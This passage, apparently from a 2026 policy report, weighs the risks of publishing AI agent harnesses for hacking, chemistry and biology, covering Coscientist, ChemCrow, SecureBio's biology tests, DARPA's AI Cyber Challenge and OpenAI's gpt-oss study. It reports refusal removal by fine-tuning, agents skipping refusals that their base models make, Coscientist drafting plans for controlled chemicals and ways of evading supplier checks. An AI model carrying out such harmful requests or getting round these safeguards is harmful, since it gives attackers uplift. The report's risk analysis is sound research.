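These older results help in judging what the withholding achieved. The website agent's success rate fell as low as 13% without its detailed prompt and documents, so the missing material mattered. But a competent programmer had most of what they needed, because the documents came from the open web, the first two agents took only 85 and 91 lines of code, and the papers described the designs. Every open-weight model in the three studies scored zero, so anyone who rebuilt the agents had to use GPT-4 through OpenAI, which could in principle have noticed and closed the account. That protection has weakened as open-weight models have improved.

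Withholding also made the work harder to check. A later revision of *LLMs as Hackers* (2023) compares similar prototypes by whether outsiders can reproduce them and notes the undisclosed documents. Fang and colleagues themselves could not explain why another group's agent did so much worse than theirs, because that group had not published its details either.

Others built comparable tools fairly soon. CyAgent appeared in August 2024, and by the end of 2025 Lin and colleagues listed two multi-agent systems, Incalmo and MAPTA, among the open-source alternatives to ARTEMIS. The Illinois group also became more open. In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) published a test with 40 critical flaws and referred readers to an appendix for the prompts of the agents they compared, including their own team design. The best result over five tries came from AutoGPT, a free general-purpose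 harness not designed for hacking. That comparison is shaky, though, because *CyberEvolver* (2026) notes that agents could pass one of the original tasks without attacking the application.

By 2026, few researchers withheld their hacking agents. Happe and Cito later updated the audit in *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) to cover 54 papers that presented such agents. Of these, 39% had released their code and another 11% had printed the prompts. Only 7% had withheld or restricted their work for security reasons, and the rest did not mention availability. More than half acknowledged that criminals could use the work, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against misuse. Some security conferences now ask for more. USENIX Security, for example, requires authors to list either their mitigations or any risks they left unmitigated.

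### Do better models need the harness less?

The 2026 measurements do not show better models making harnesses unnecessary, so publishing a harness can still matter. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) analysed 28 systems and found two kinds of failure. Better tools and prompts fixed some failures. Others came from poor planning and persisted across models, because the agents could not judge how hard a line of attack would be. A new harness that estimated difficulty completed up to 91% of a set of hacking puzzles with frontier models, 39% to 49% more than the baselines. On a simulated company network, it compromised four of five machines, while earlier systems compromised two.

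The 2024 team of agents had a 4.3-fold advantage on a single try, but the tests and baselines differ too much to conclude that harnesses now add far less. And an agent that already solves over 60% of the puzzles cannot improve fourfold.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested the question more directly, on general assistant tasks. It predicted in advance that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but the results were mixed. Among Anthropic's models, the effect of the harness grew with capability on the harder tasks, and the benefit of using several agents varied by model family. The effect of the harness also varies by task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how far different harnesses agree on which models are best, with 1 as full agreement. The score was 0.85 on one test of reproducing research and 0.15 on a web-browsing test, though both estimates are very uncertain.

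The evidence is thinner for hacking. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compared an older harness running an open-weight model with a newer system running a frontier model. The newer system completed every attack in the test. The older one completed about half the steps on the targets it failed to break, and it ran on ordinary university hardware with no supplier that could refuse it. The two systems differed in both model and harness, so it is unclear which accounted for the gap. Adding a better memory to each system helped neither, so some harness features are evidently worth much less than others.

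A harness may also be more useful in combination with others. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that, for every task in a test of reproducing research, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 could solve it in at least one of several harnesses. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) argues that a mix of different harnesses beats any single one for hacking. If so, a new attack framework can help someone who already has several, provided it works differently from them.

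Harnesses are becoming less scarce faster than they are becoming less useful. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), the small model GPT-5.4-mini wrote a harness for itself that raised its accuracy by 17 to 22 percentage points. Harnesses written by stronger models raised it by up to 31 points. Building one that can work on a live network for ten hours is probably harder, but the skill needed is clearly falling. One more published harness now saves a capable attacker some time and money and probably little else. It does more for people who can install software but could not build or debug such a system, even with a model's help. Well-staffed security teams also benefit less because they could build their own, so small organisations have the most to gain from a free one.

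## Coscientist and ChemCrow: laboratory agents withheld and partly published

An agent that makes chemicals needs a laboratory, whereas an attack framework can run entirely on a computer. In April 2023, two university teams described chemistry agents built on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the month before. Coscientist, from Carnegie Mellon University, could search the web, write code and operate laboratory robots. ChemCrow, from the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Rochester, gave GPT-4 a set of specialist chemistry tools. The Coscientist team withheld its code, while the ChemCrow team published most of its tools.

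### What the two agents did

*Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) describes how Coscientist divided its work among several models. A GPT-4 model called the Planner took the user's request and could issue four commands: search the web, search technical manuals, run code, or run an experiment. A second language model did the web searches, and a third could summarise long manuals.

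Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) published the final version, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, in *Nature* that December. They tested the system on six kinds of task. In the most demanding laboratory test, they gave it a robot that moves small amounts of liquid, a heating module and a set of stock solutions, and asked it to run two standard reactions. Coscientist looked up the reactions, chose the reagents, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. It first used a wrong command for the heating module, which was newer than GPT-4's training data, then found the right one in the manual. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions. Chemical analysis detected both expected products.

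Web access clearly improved planning. GPT-4 with web access got full marks for four of seven common compounds and was the only set-up to pass on ibuprofen. Coscientist also wrote working code for a cloud laboratory, a company that runs experiments for remote customers. The equipment injected an air bubble along with the sample, which the team took as evidence that cloud laboratories need automated quality checks.

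ChemCrow (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) was simpler than Coscientist. It ran a single GPT-4 model in a loop with its tools. The first version had 13 tools and the final one had 18, for tasks such as finding a molecule's price, checking patents, predicting a reaction and planning a synthesis.

In the final version of *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) had ChemCrow make an insect repellent and three known catalysts on RoboRXN, IBM's robotic laboratory, and all four syntheses worked. When the platform rejected a procedure, for example because it used too little solvent, ChemCrow revised it until the platform accepted it, a job that normally needs a person. Four expert chemists compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 alone on 14 tasks and generally preferred ChemCrow, though GPT-4 did better on famous molecules that it could recall from training.

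The team also acknowledged that anyone with access to the same tools could use them one at a time and would probably get the same result. This matters for judging marginal risk because it implies that the harness saved its user time and reduced the skill needed, but did not make anything new possible.

### Safety tests

The Coscientist team tried 11 prompts asking for controlled drugs or chemical weapons. For four of them (36%), the agent produced a synthesis plan and then looked up how to carry it out. It refused the other seven, five of them only after a web search returned more information about the substance. Nobody made any of the substances. Boiko and colleagues expected the agent to be worse at recognising lesser-known dangerous compounds.

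These results were worrying for 2023, but the evidence is limited. Even if the 11 prompts were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 69%. Making a compound also takes much more than a plan, and the same agent made mistakes in some of its plans for harmless compounds.

ChemCrow checked every synthesis request against international lists of chemical weapons and their precursors, and stopped if it found a match. The final version also warned the user if a molecule closely resembled a listed one. In the paper's examples, the agent went ahead with a request for a common painkiller and gave safety advice, but stopped when a request involved a controlled chemical. A fixed rule like this is more predictable than a model's judgement, but it covers only listed chemicals and molecules that closely resemble them, and anyone running their own copy of the code can delete it.

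### What each team released

In their April preprint, Boiko and colleagues cited safety concerns and said they would release the data, code and prompts with later versions of the work. By December they had set a stricter condition, that full release would wait for US regulations on AI and its scientific uses. They named no particular law or agency, so it is hard to say what would satisfy this condition. Reviewers could use the system through a web application, and the team published a simpler version that it warned might not give the same results.

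According to the same statement, others could reproduce the outcomes with agent frameworks already in active development. If so, withholding the code mainly hindered people who could not build such a system themselves, much as with the hacking prompts the Illinois group withheld a few months later.

The ChemCrow team released the agent set-up and 12 of its 18 tools. The package's notice, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, attributes the gaps to restrictions on the use of outside services, not to safety. It does not list the missing tools, but they probably include a reaction classifier that ran on proprietary software and the tool that controlled IBM's RoboRXN robots. IBM had given the team only limited access to RoboRXN, for the syntheses in the paper. A commercial restriction therefore partly served as a safeguard, because downloading the package did not give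 users access to a laboratory.

The ChemCrow team also warns in its notice that the public package will not reproduce the paper's results, whereas the Coscientist team said others could match its results even though it withheld its code. Bran and colleagues added that exact repetition is also difficult because users have little control over a closed model such as GPT-4. They suggested open models as a possible remedy, perhaps with some loss of reasoning ability.

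The ChemCrow paper's assessment of the danger softened between versions. The 2023 abstract warned of a "significant risk of misuse". The 2024 paper concluded that extensive mitigation was "not currently essential" because ChemCrow's risks were similar to those of the separate open-source tools, though new tools could change this. This marginal-risk argument has the same weakness as the one for ARTEMIS. The paper also promotes ChemCrow as lowering the barrier for non-experts, which the separate tools do not do. ChemCrow can lower that barrier and still add little risk only if the chemical know-how that software can provide is a small part of what a malicious non-expert lacks.

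### Why physical action changes the question

A published chemistry agent is probably harder to misuse than a published cyberattack framework. Someone who downloads an attack framework can use it against a target the same day and easily retry thousands of times. The user of a chemistry agent still needs reagents, equipment, a place to work and enough skill to notice when something has gone wrong. Suppliers may refuse an order or report it, and a failed attempt uses up materials and may injure the user. In the 2023 Coscientist and ChemCrow projects, researchers with proper laboratories had dealt with these obstacles before the agent started.

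As a made-up example, suppose a person has a 20% chance of producing a correct plan, a 5% chance of then getting the materials and equipment, and a 10% chance of making the plan work with them. Their overall chance of success is 0.1%. An agent that raises the chance of a correct plan to 60% would raise the overall chance to 0.3%, and even a perfect plan would raise it only to 0.5%. If a computer intrusion required only a correct plan and a laptop, the same agent would raise the chance of success from 20% to 60%.

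The agent still triples the risk in the laboratory case, and one success with a biological or chemical weapon could do far more harm than one intrusion. The people who gain most from an agent's plan are also likely to fail at the bench work, because those with the skill to do that work can often write the plan themselves. The calculation assumes that the agent helps only with planning. An agent that could troubleshoot failed experiments or run a robot would raise the last figure too.

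Researchers have few direct measurements of this. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a large gap between using AI to describe a dangerous design and carrying it out, especially for people without expertise, and notes that few public studies have tested whether AI helps people carry one out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one real-world study in which AI systems without the relevant safeguards gave substantially more help than internet access alone with stand-in tasks for acquiring a bioweapon. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of refusals in biology, reviews such studies and concludes that high test scores overstate what people can do in a laboratory, but that AI probably helps somewhat.

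### Later laboratory agents

Scientific agents now work on tasks for much longer. According to *Speak to a Protein*, Kosmos works for hours on a single task, reading thousands of papers and running tens of thousands of lines of analysis code. Laboratory work has advanced more slowly. *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models* reports that most uses of language models in catalysis are still proofs of concept, with hand-picked tools and considerable human oversight.

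Biology now has specialist agents, including Biomni, CRISPR-GPT and STELLA, but a user may not need one. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that general-purpose models also do well at biological research when they have suitable tools. Publishing another specialist harness therefore probably adds less than it would have in 2023.

*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), however, found that AI agents for biology can fail to refuse harmful requests that their underlying models refuse when used alone. The ARTEMIS team had already seen the same problem in hacking.

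### Testing agents on biological work

Liu and colleagues at SecureBio, a US biosecurity organisation, tested eight models on three stages of laboratory work with DNA: designing fragments, getting an order past suppliers' safety checks, and programming a liquid-handling robot. They also paid expert biologists to attempt the same tasks. Every model beat the median expert at all three stages.

The comparison with experts is less decisive than it sounds. The experts averaged only 20% to 33%, had at most five hours per task, and lost points for programming errors as well as biological ones. They also worked without AI, so the comparison shows that the tasks are hard for a biologist working alone. It doesn't show that an agent can replace a laboratory team. The models did best where published protocols existed and worst on the supplier checks, which required a new idea.

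The team then tested the task on a physical robot. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for a laboratory robot in three separate experiments, and each time the robot assembled DNA with the expected sequence. A human assistant sent the model photographs of the equipment, told it where the materials were and passed on error messages. This did much of the job of a harness, so the experiments used no elaborate one. The materials came from a standard commercial kit with harmless test DNA. The result suggests that the missing Coscientist code would add little today for someone who already had the robot and the materials.

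Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at the supplier-check task, although the researchers had tried to hide its purpose. The open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, rarely refused anything. A malicious user can switch models, so refusals by the strictest models protect against misuse only to the extent that the other models are less capable.

A second SecureBio team tested agents that operate biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or propose molecules. These tools used to require specialist skill, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that agents now let less skilled people operate them in ordinary language. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) split a hazardous protein-design job into a planning task and eight steps, and ran each of 15 models ten times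 on every part. They withheld the pathogen's identity, the properties they asked the agents to change and the scoring details. They did all the work on computers.

Seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused everything. Of the rest, only Google's Gemini 3 Pro got full marks on each of the eight steps at least once. But multiplying its success rates gives it just under a 3% chance of getting all eight right in one pass, even though the test supplied correct answers from earlier steps where needed. Repeated attempts would help, but only a user who could tell a good answer from a bad one would know when to stop. Newer models would probably do better.

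Eleven human experts attempted three of the nine tasks. They averaged 0.55 out of 1 on planning, compared with 0.88 for Gemini 3 Pro, but they matched or beat nearly all the models' overall averages at running the design tool. The agents were strongest at planning, which people find hard to learn from a manual. However, graders scored each plan against a list of steps, so a high score doesn't mean that anyone had followed the plan successfully.

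The four open-weight models did worse than the best closed ones on most tasks, partly because Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 often stopped before using any tools. When Cai and colleagues left out those runs, both models scored above the experts' average at operating the design tool. A better harness or a newer model could fix early stopping, so the closed models' lead may be smaller than it looks. But all four open-weight models scored zero on a step that required biological judgement, even with the stopped runs left out.

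Neither test includes growing, storing or using an organism. The tests are most useful for showing which obstacles AI has already lowered. RAND, a US research institute, has studied other parts of the problem. According to *BioTIER*, RAND's tests of leading models found substantial biological and chemical expertise that people could misuse. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, also rate biological design tools by their capabilities, misuse potential, maturity and accessibility. Of these criteria, a decision to publish most directly affects accessibility.

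### Where checks can still work

Laboratory experiments can be checked at several points that don't exist for someone hacking from a laptop. In 2023, Boiko and colleagues considered fully monitored cloud laboratories safer than machines that anyone can connect to remotely, because the laboratory's staff can screen requests and stop an experiment. They also wanted specialists to approve sensitive experiments. Both checks still work after an agent's code is published, as long as its user needs someone else's laboratory.

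Automation could weaken this protection if agents send designs straight to machines. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that design platforms are starting to connect to automated and cloud laboratories, though most of these links are still mock-ups or dry runs. It proposes screening at the design stage, where software can detect an intended change that a DNA supplier might miss. A platform's operator could enforce this check on its own customers, but not on someone running published tools at home. That person would still have to order materials, so suppliers' checks matter more as the software spreads. The SecureBio results give suppliers a reason to strengthen those checks now.

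## The AI Cyber Challenge: complete systems published for defenders

The Coscientist team withheld its code over safety concerns, but the US government offered prizes for systems that find security flaws in software and required the finalists to publish theirs. The AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025 under DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, with support from its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Teams had to build systems that find and repair flaws without human help. DARPA calls these cyber reasoning systems, and each is a harness that connects language models to conventional code-analysis tools.

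Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025. For about 143 hours, their systems worked without human help on copies of real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later reviewed the contest in *SoK*, using all seven teams' code and the organisers' records. Several of these researchers belonged to the winning team or to the company that ran the contest, though they are frank about what went wrong.

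### How Atlantis finds and repairs a flaw

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with Atlantis. The system receives either a whole program or a recent change to one, and searches for flaws in two ways at once. One search uses fuzzing, a conventional technique that runs a program repeatedly with altered inputs until something goes wrong. Random alterations rarely produce a valid PDF or spreadsheet, so language models read the code and write scripts that generate more promising inputs.

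In the other search, language models and a conventional code scanner pick out suspicious passages of code. One agent looks for an input that makes the program reach the passage, and another tries to trigger the flaw there. The two searches share their results, so the fuzzer can start from an agent's input that almost worked.

Language models sometimes report flaws that don't exist, so Atlantis has to check each report. It runs the program with the suspect input and counts the input as proof if it causes a crash or a memory error. Atlantis did not attempt repairs without such proof, although three other finalists sometimes did.

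Atlantis then gives the crash report and the code to eight repair agents with different designs, two of them ready-made coding agents. They use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the team also trained a version of Meta's open-weight Llama to fetch relevant code. To test a proposed repair, Atlantis rebuilds the program, reruns the crashing input and runs the project's own tests. A language model also checks whether the repair fixes the cause. Failed repairs go back to the agents with the error report, and repair work stops when any agent succeeds.

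### Results of the final

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% and repaired 25%. The 43 repairs are 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those found, though DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found. A repair took 45 minutes on average.

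Simple methods could find or fix many of the planted flaws. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 with ordinary fuzzing and no language model. A simple repair agent that started from the crashing inputs fixed 31, and Claude Code fixed 33. They conclude that a system using only such methods could have finished in the top three if it had run reliably. The second- and third-placed systems largely stopped scoring partway through, possibly because one large program filled their disks. Language models still helped, since six of the seven systems found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed.

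The table's spending and accuracy figures come from the review. The last column shows each team's total spending, including the cost of finding flaws, divided by its number of correct repairs.

| System | Score | Total spending | Correct repairs | Spending per correct repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 392.8 | $103,300 | 31 of 37 | $3,300 |
| Buttercup | 219.4 | $39,600 | 19 of 24 | $2,100 |
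| RoboDuck | 210.7 | $31,800 | 20 of 63 | $1,600 |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | $75,400 | 14 of 60 | $5,400 |
| Artiphishell | 135.9 | $57,800 | 11 of 11 | $5,300 |
| BugBuster | 105.0 | $39,800 | 3 of 4 | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,800 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 |

These costs are far above the $152 per task that DARPA publicised. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a task could be a proof, a repair, a verdict on someone else's bug report, or a bundle linking several of these. The teams together spent about $359,000, so $152 per task implies roughly 2,400 successful tasks. By the review's figures, the teams made only about 430 correct submissions, excluding duplicates, at over $800 each. DARPA's figure probably includes duplicates, because Lacrosse alone produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. A repair to important software may be good value even at $3,300.

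About a fifth of the repairs from the two leading systems were wrong. In the review's own tests of simpler agents, experts found that 38% to 46% of the repairs that passed every automated check were wrong. One repair stopped an image program from crashing but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, reports that 20% to 40% of a later set of 630 AI-written repairs were wrong despite passing the checks. Someone who understands the program therefore still has to read each repair.

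The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had repaired 12. Woeste describes in *Hack to the Future* how outside engineers reproduced 27 candidates before reporting any to the projects. Some were not security problems under the project's own rules, and developers had already fixed others, so the real benefit was somewhat smaller than any of the three counts.

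### Why DARPA required publication

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) required teams to publish their systems if they competed in the final or accepted prizes from the semifinal onwards. Each finalist had won $2 million in the semifinal, and the winner of the final received another $4 million. Finalists had two weeks after the final to release their code, and any models they had made for it, under a recognised open-source licence. If a team did not, DARPA could publish the system itself.

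The rules exempted outside commercial products, so the release did not include the closed models the systems relied on. Anyone who downloads a system has to connect it to a model. About 94% of the teams' spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The contest provides little evidence of how well the systems work with open-weight models, because only one team used one in the final.

DARPA did not explain the requirement in the rules, but officials gave reasons elsewhere. At the launch in 2023, according to ITPro's *‘AI Cyber Challenge’ shows US gov is already acting*, the White House wanted the winning code "put to use right away" to protect vital software, with help from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. When the results came out, DARPA's director said publication gave defenders the tools immediately. Volunteers who could not pay for such a system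 write much of the software that hospitals and utilities depend on. In a post on Openwall (2024), an OpenSSF employee who worked on the contest hoped the tools would eventually find and fix flaws in all software.

Zhang and colleagues warn of two risks that DARPA's announcement does not discuss. Attackers could adapt the designs to build attacks automatically, or use the proofs of real flaws before users had the repairs. The organisers therefore kept details of those flaws confidential until a fix was available or, as a rule, 90 days had passed. Zhang and colleagues argue that publishing the systems themselves helps defenders find and repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. Their case for release depends on how quickly people repair the flaws they find.

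### What happened after publication

Four teams published their systems on the day DARPA announced the winners, and the other three had followed by late September 2025. But Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined all seven in *OSS-CRS* and found them "largely unusable outside their original teams". Atlantis, for example, needed more than 20 virtual machines on a cloud set-up that had closed after the final.

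That judgement is a little harsh. Chin and colleagues come from the winning team and were presenting a replacement. They themselves list standalone versions of three systems and instructions for running a fourth locally. Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025) had announced a version of the second-placed system that runs on an ordinary laptop. Still, the same obstacles would have slowed an attacker who downloaded Atlantis.

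The replacement, OSS-CRS, runs the contest systems on one machine. It works with more than 1,000 projects that already use OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service for open-source software. In a trial on eight of these projects, with $50 of language-model use per run, Atlantis found ten unknown flaws, three of them serious. An attacker could have run the same search for the same price. When the paper appeared, maintainers (the people who look after a project's code) had fixed three of the ten flaws, confirmed one and not yet responded about the other six.

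OpenSSF, an organization outside the university, adopted OSS-CRS in April 2026. According to OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) from that month, the group had integrated all the finalists' flaw-finding systems. However, work on running them remotely had stalled because there was no cloud account, and the group still had to add ways to remove duplicates and sort the findings.

DARPA also set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software. By March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000. Operators of critical infrastructure were slower to take part, and Theori, which came third, had agreements with fewer than five. Some operators did not see how the systems would fit their equipment, and others could not get permission.

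Maintainers have fixed a fair number of the flaws these systems found. Woeste reports that Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, of which maintainers had fixed nine and confirmed eight more. The fourth-placed team, FuzzingBrain, lists 62 flaws in 26 projects, with 43 confirmed and 36 fixed. These figures do not show how many of the fixes used code the AI wrote.

Nearly all of these results come from the teams that built the systems, which could have done the same work with private code. None of the figures include outsiders who downloaded a system and used it on their own software. The results show that the systems are useful, but they are therefore weak evidence that publishing them was useful. The clearest benefit of publication so far is that OpenSSF could bring rival teams' systems together.

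No reports of misuse of the published systems have come to light. Zhang and colleagues discuss the danger but report no cases. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attack seldom reveals which tool found the flaw. Attackers also have simpler options now. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz describes a hobbyist who asked GPT-5.6 Sol to look for serious bugs in code that Ubuntu, a popular operating system, relies on. Two hours later, he had one that could let hackers take over servers.

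### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Defenders and attackers can both use a newly found flaw, but a repair mainly helps defenders. Security teams can run an attack framework such as ARTEX on their own systems to find weaknesses, but a contest system also proposes fixes. DARPA scored repairs higher, with up to 6 points for a repair and 2 for proof of a flaw. Such a proof also falls short of an attack, since crashing a program is usually easier than taking control of it.

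But an attacker can use the systems to search for flaws and ignore the repairs. OSS-CRS already separates the two functions. Four of its first five components found flaws, and one repaired them. Attackers can also learn from a published repair where the flaw was. Similar information helped GPT-4, which did far better in the University of Illinois experiments when it had a description of the flaw. People who don't install a repair may therefore be in more danger after its release than before.

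Finding flaws has also become much faster than fixing them. Chin and colleagues note that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs from the first week of a joint project with OpenAI but only 64 proposed code changes, with many findings still in confidential disclosure. Fernholz reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's latest security model had found 948 potential problems in the Linux kernel alone, and that defenders felt they had more work than their resources could handle.

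AI companies have taken different approaches to the backlog. After the contest, engineers checked every finding before a maintainer saw it. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic now sends unreviewed AI reports to projects that ask for them. This gets warnings out sooner but leaves the checking to the maintainers. OpenAI has concentrated on repairs, and by its own count, over 500,000 findings have been marked as fixed across 30,000 codebases (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*). Repairs can apparently be scaled up too, at least where a project has the staff to review the results.

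An accepted repair protects users only after they install it. An ARPA-H official said that patching software in healthcare takes an average of 491 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. The 45 minutes it took to write a repair in the final is negligible by comparison.

Suppose a published system can find 100 flaws in widely used software. Maintainers fix 58 of them, which is FuzzingBrain's rate, and we assume for illustration that half of all users install each fix. The fixes then remove 29% of the exposure, leaving 71%. The release makes users safer if attackers would have found the same flaws anyway, but less safe if attackers find them only because of the release, since flaws that nobody was exploiting are then open to attack on most machines. By late 2026 the first case seems closer to the truth, because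 general-purpose models can find serious flaws without a contest system.

Developers can avoid the delay for new code by checking each change before release, so that the flaws they remove never reach users. Two thirds of the scored challenges in the final involved checking a change this way, and language models were good at it. Of the 22 planted flaws that the systems found and fuzzing missed, 15 were in recent changes. Hospitals still need someone to install repairs for the older software they already run.

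## gpt-oss: testing open weights as part of an agent before release

The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge came without the closed models that did most of their language work, so anyone who downloaded one still needed an account with a model supplier. In August 2025, the month of the final, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss, which people can run without an account. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried, before the release, to find out what a determined attacker could do with the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI trained versions of it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, gave them tools, and compared them with models that people could already use.

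Developers of open models had usually measured how often the published version refused harmful requests. But an attacker can remove the refusals and train the model further, so OpenAI tested altered versions of gpt-oss before release. These mostly scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold. In biology, they scored about the same as other open models or slightly higher. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish.

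### How OpenAI set up the test

The imagined attacker has technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The team simulated this attacker using OpenAI's best training methods. It first reduced the model's refusals to almost zero without making the model less capable. It then trained one version for biology, with a web browser, and another for hacking, with a browser and a command line for running code. OpenAI did not publish the altered versions.

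In biology, the team compared the results with those of three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It also tested a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3 or by splitting a harmful job into innocent-looking questions, as in the Berkeley experiment. In hacking, the team compared the results only with those of the ordinary o3, which hardly ever refused the tasks.

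The comparison with o3 also helped OpenAI judge whether gpt-oss was below High, a level of dangerous ability defined in its internal rules. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so a model weaker than o3 should be too. The margin for error was small, because OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

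### What the altered models could do

The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

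Extra training barely helped with hacking. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The team also tried five simulated networks, four of them rated easy, and no model completed any of them without hints. The team estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. Someone searching a private copy of open-source code could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would probably be noticed long before that.

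Wallace and colleagues conclude that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier. The altered gpt-oss was generally the best open model in biology, but nobody had given the other models the same training and tools. When the team compared the ordinary gpt-oss, without a browser, with the other ordinary models, at least one of those usually came close to it or beat it. The other models would plausibly have improved with training too, but the team did not check.

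OpenAI was also judging its own product, although it brought in SecureBio for part of the testing. It thanks outsiders for feedback, including Daniel Kang, whose group at Illinois had withheld its own hacking prompts. The objection about moving baselines applies here too. Wallace and colleagues accept it and say that developers should consider a model's absolute danger as well as its marginal risk. They judged both acceptable for gpt-oss.

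### Why the model needs tools and a harness

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. A test of the published model as a plain chatbot would have missed both effects. On one set of questions about biological threats, the published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the human experts.

Testing a model only as a chatbot can also give a misleading picture of how often it refuses. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of a set of openly malicious hacking questions, but never refused when CAISI ran it as an agent and asked it to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). The agent's tasks did not mention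 a criminal purpose, which a competent attacker would also leave out.

In OpenAI's hacking tests, the altered model often failed because it managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up on a promising approach too early. More hacking knowledge would not fix these problems, but a harness built for long jobs, such as ARTEMIS, might. Wallace and colleagues used only a basic harness, and they acknowledge that sub-agents, specialist software or a combination with other models might have raised the scores. Testing the model with tools was much better than testing it as a chatbot, but they did not test the strongest system that someone could have built around it.

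Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) makes a broader version of this criticism. It argues that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk, and that evaluators should look at the model, harness, tools and degree of autonomy together. The consultancy works for the US government on cyber operations and has an interest in making the subject seem urgent, but the ARTEMIS results support the basic point.

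### How the result aged

Later research tried one of the combinations that OpenAI had left out. In the ARTEMIS-based experiment by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b could solve difficult security exercises only as the supervisor of sub-agents running GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, four months after gpt-oss, so the same gpt-oss weights became useful for something that nobody could have tested in August.

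OpenAI considered closed models only as something an attacker might use instead of gpt-oss. It reasoned that if an attacker can get more from o3, publishing a weaker model adds little risk. That reasoning does not cover an attacker who uses both, with the open model planning the attack and the closed model doing the hard parts.

This finding limits what the 2025 test can establish, but it does not show that OpenAI was wrong to publish. The company could still watch for suspicious requests to GPT-5.2. Another open model could have been the supervisor, so withholding gpt-oss might have changed very little. The test gave a fair estimate for one model in a simple harness in the month of release, and a developer who wants to rely on it later needs to repeat it with newer harnesses and partners. If the new result is bad, the developer can only warn people and improve defences.

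### The strongest open-weight models of 2026

Open models have since become much better agents. Evaluators often express the remaining gap as the number of months between the release of a closed model and the later release of an open model with a similar score. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), used 70 short hacking tasks and a few simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a hacking index from the research group Epoch AI. CAISI has published estimates of the gap for two models.

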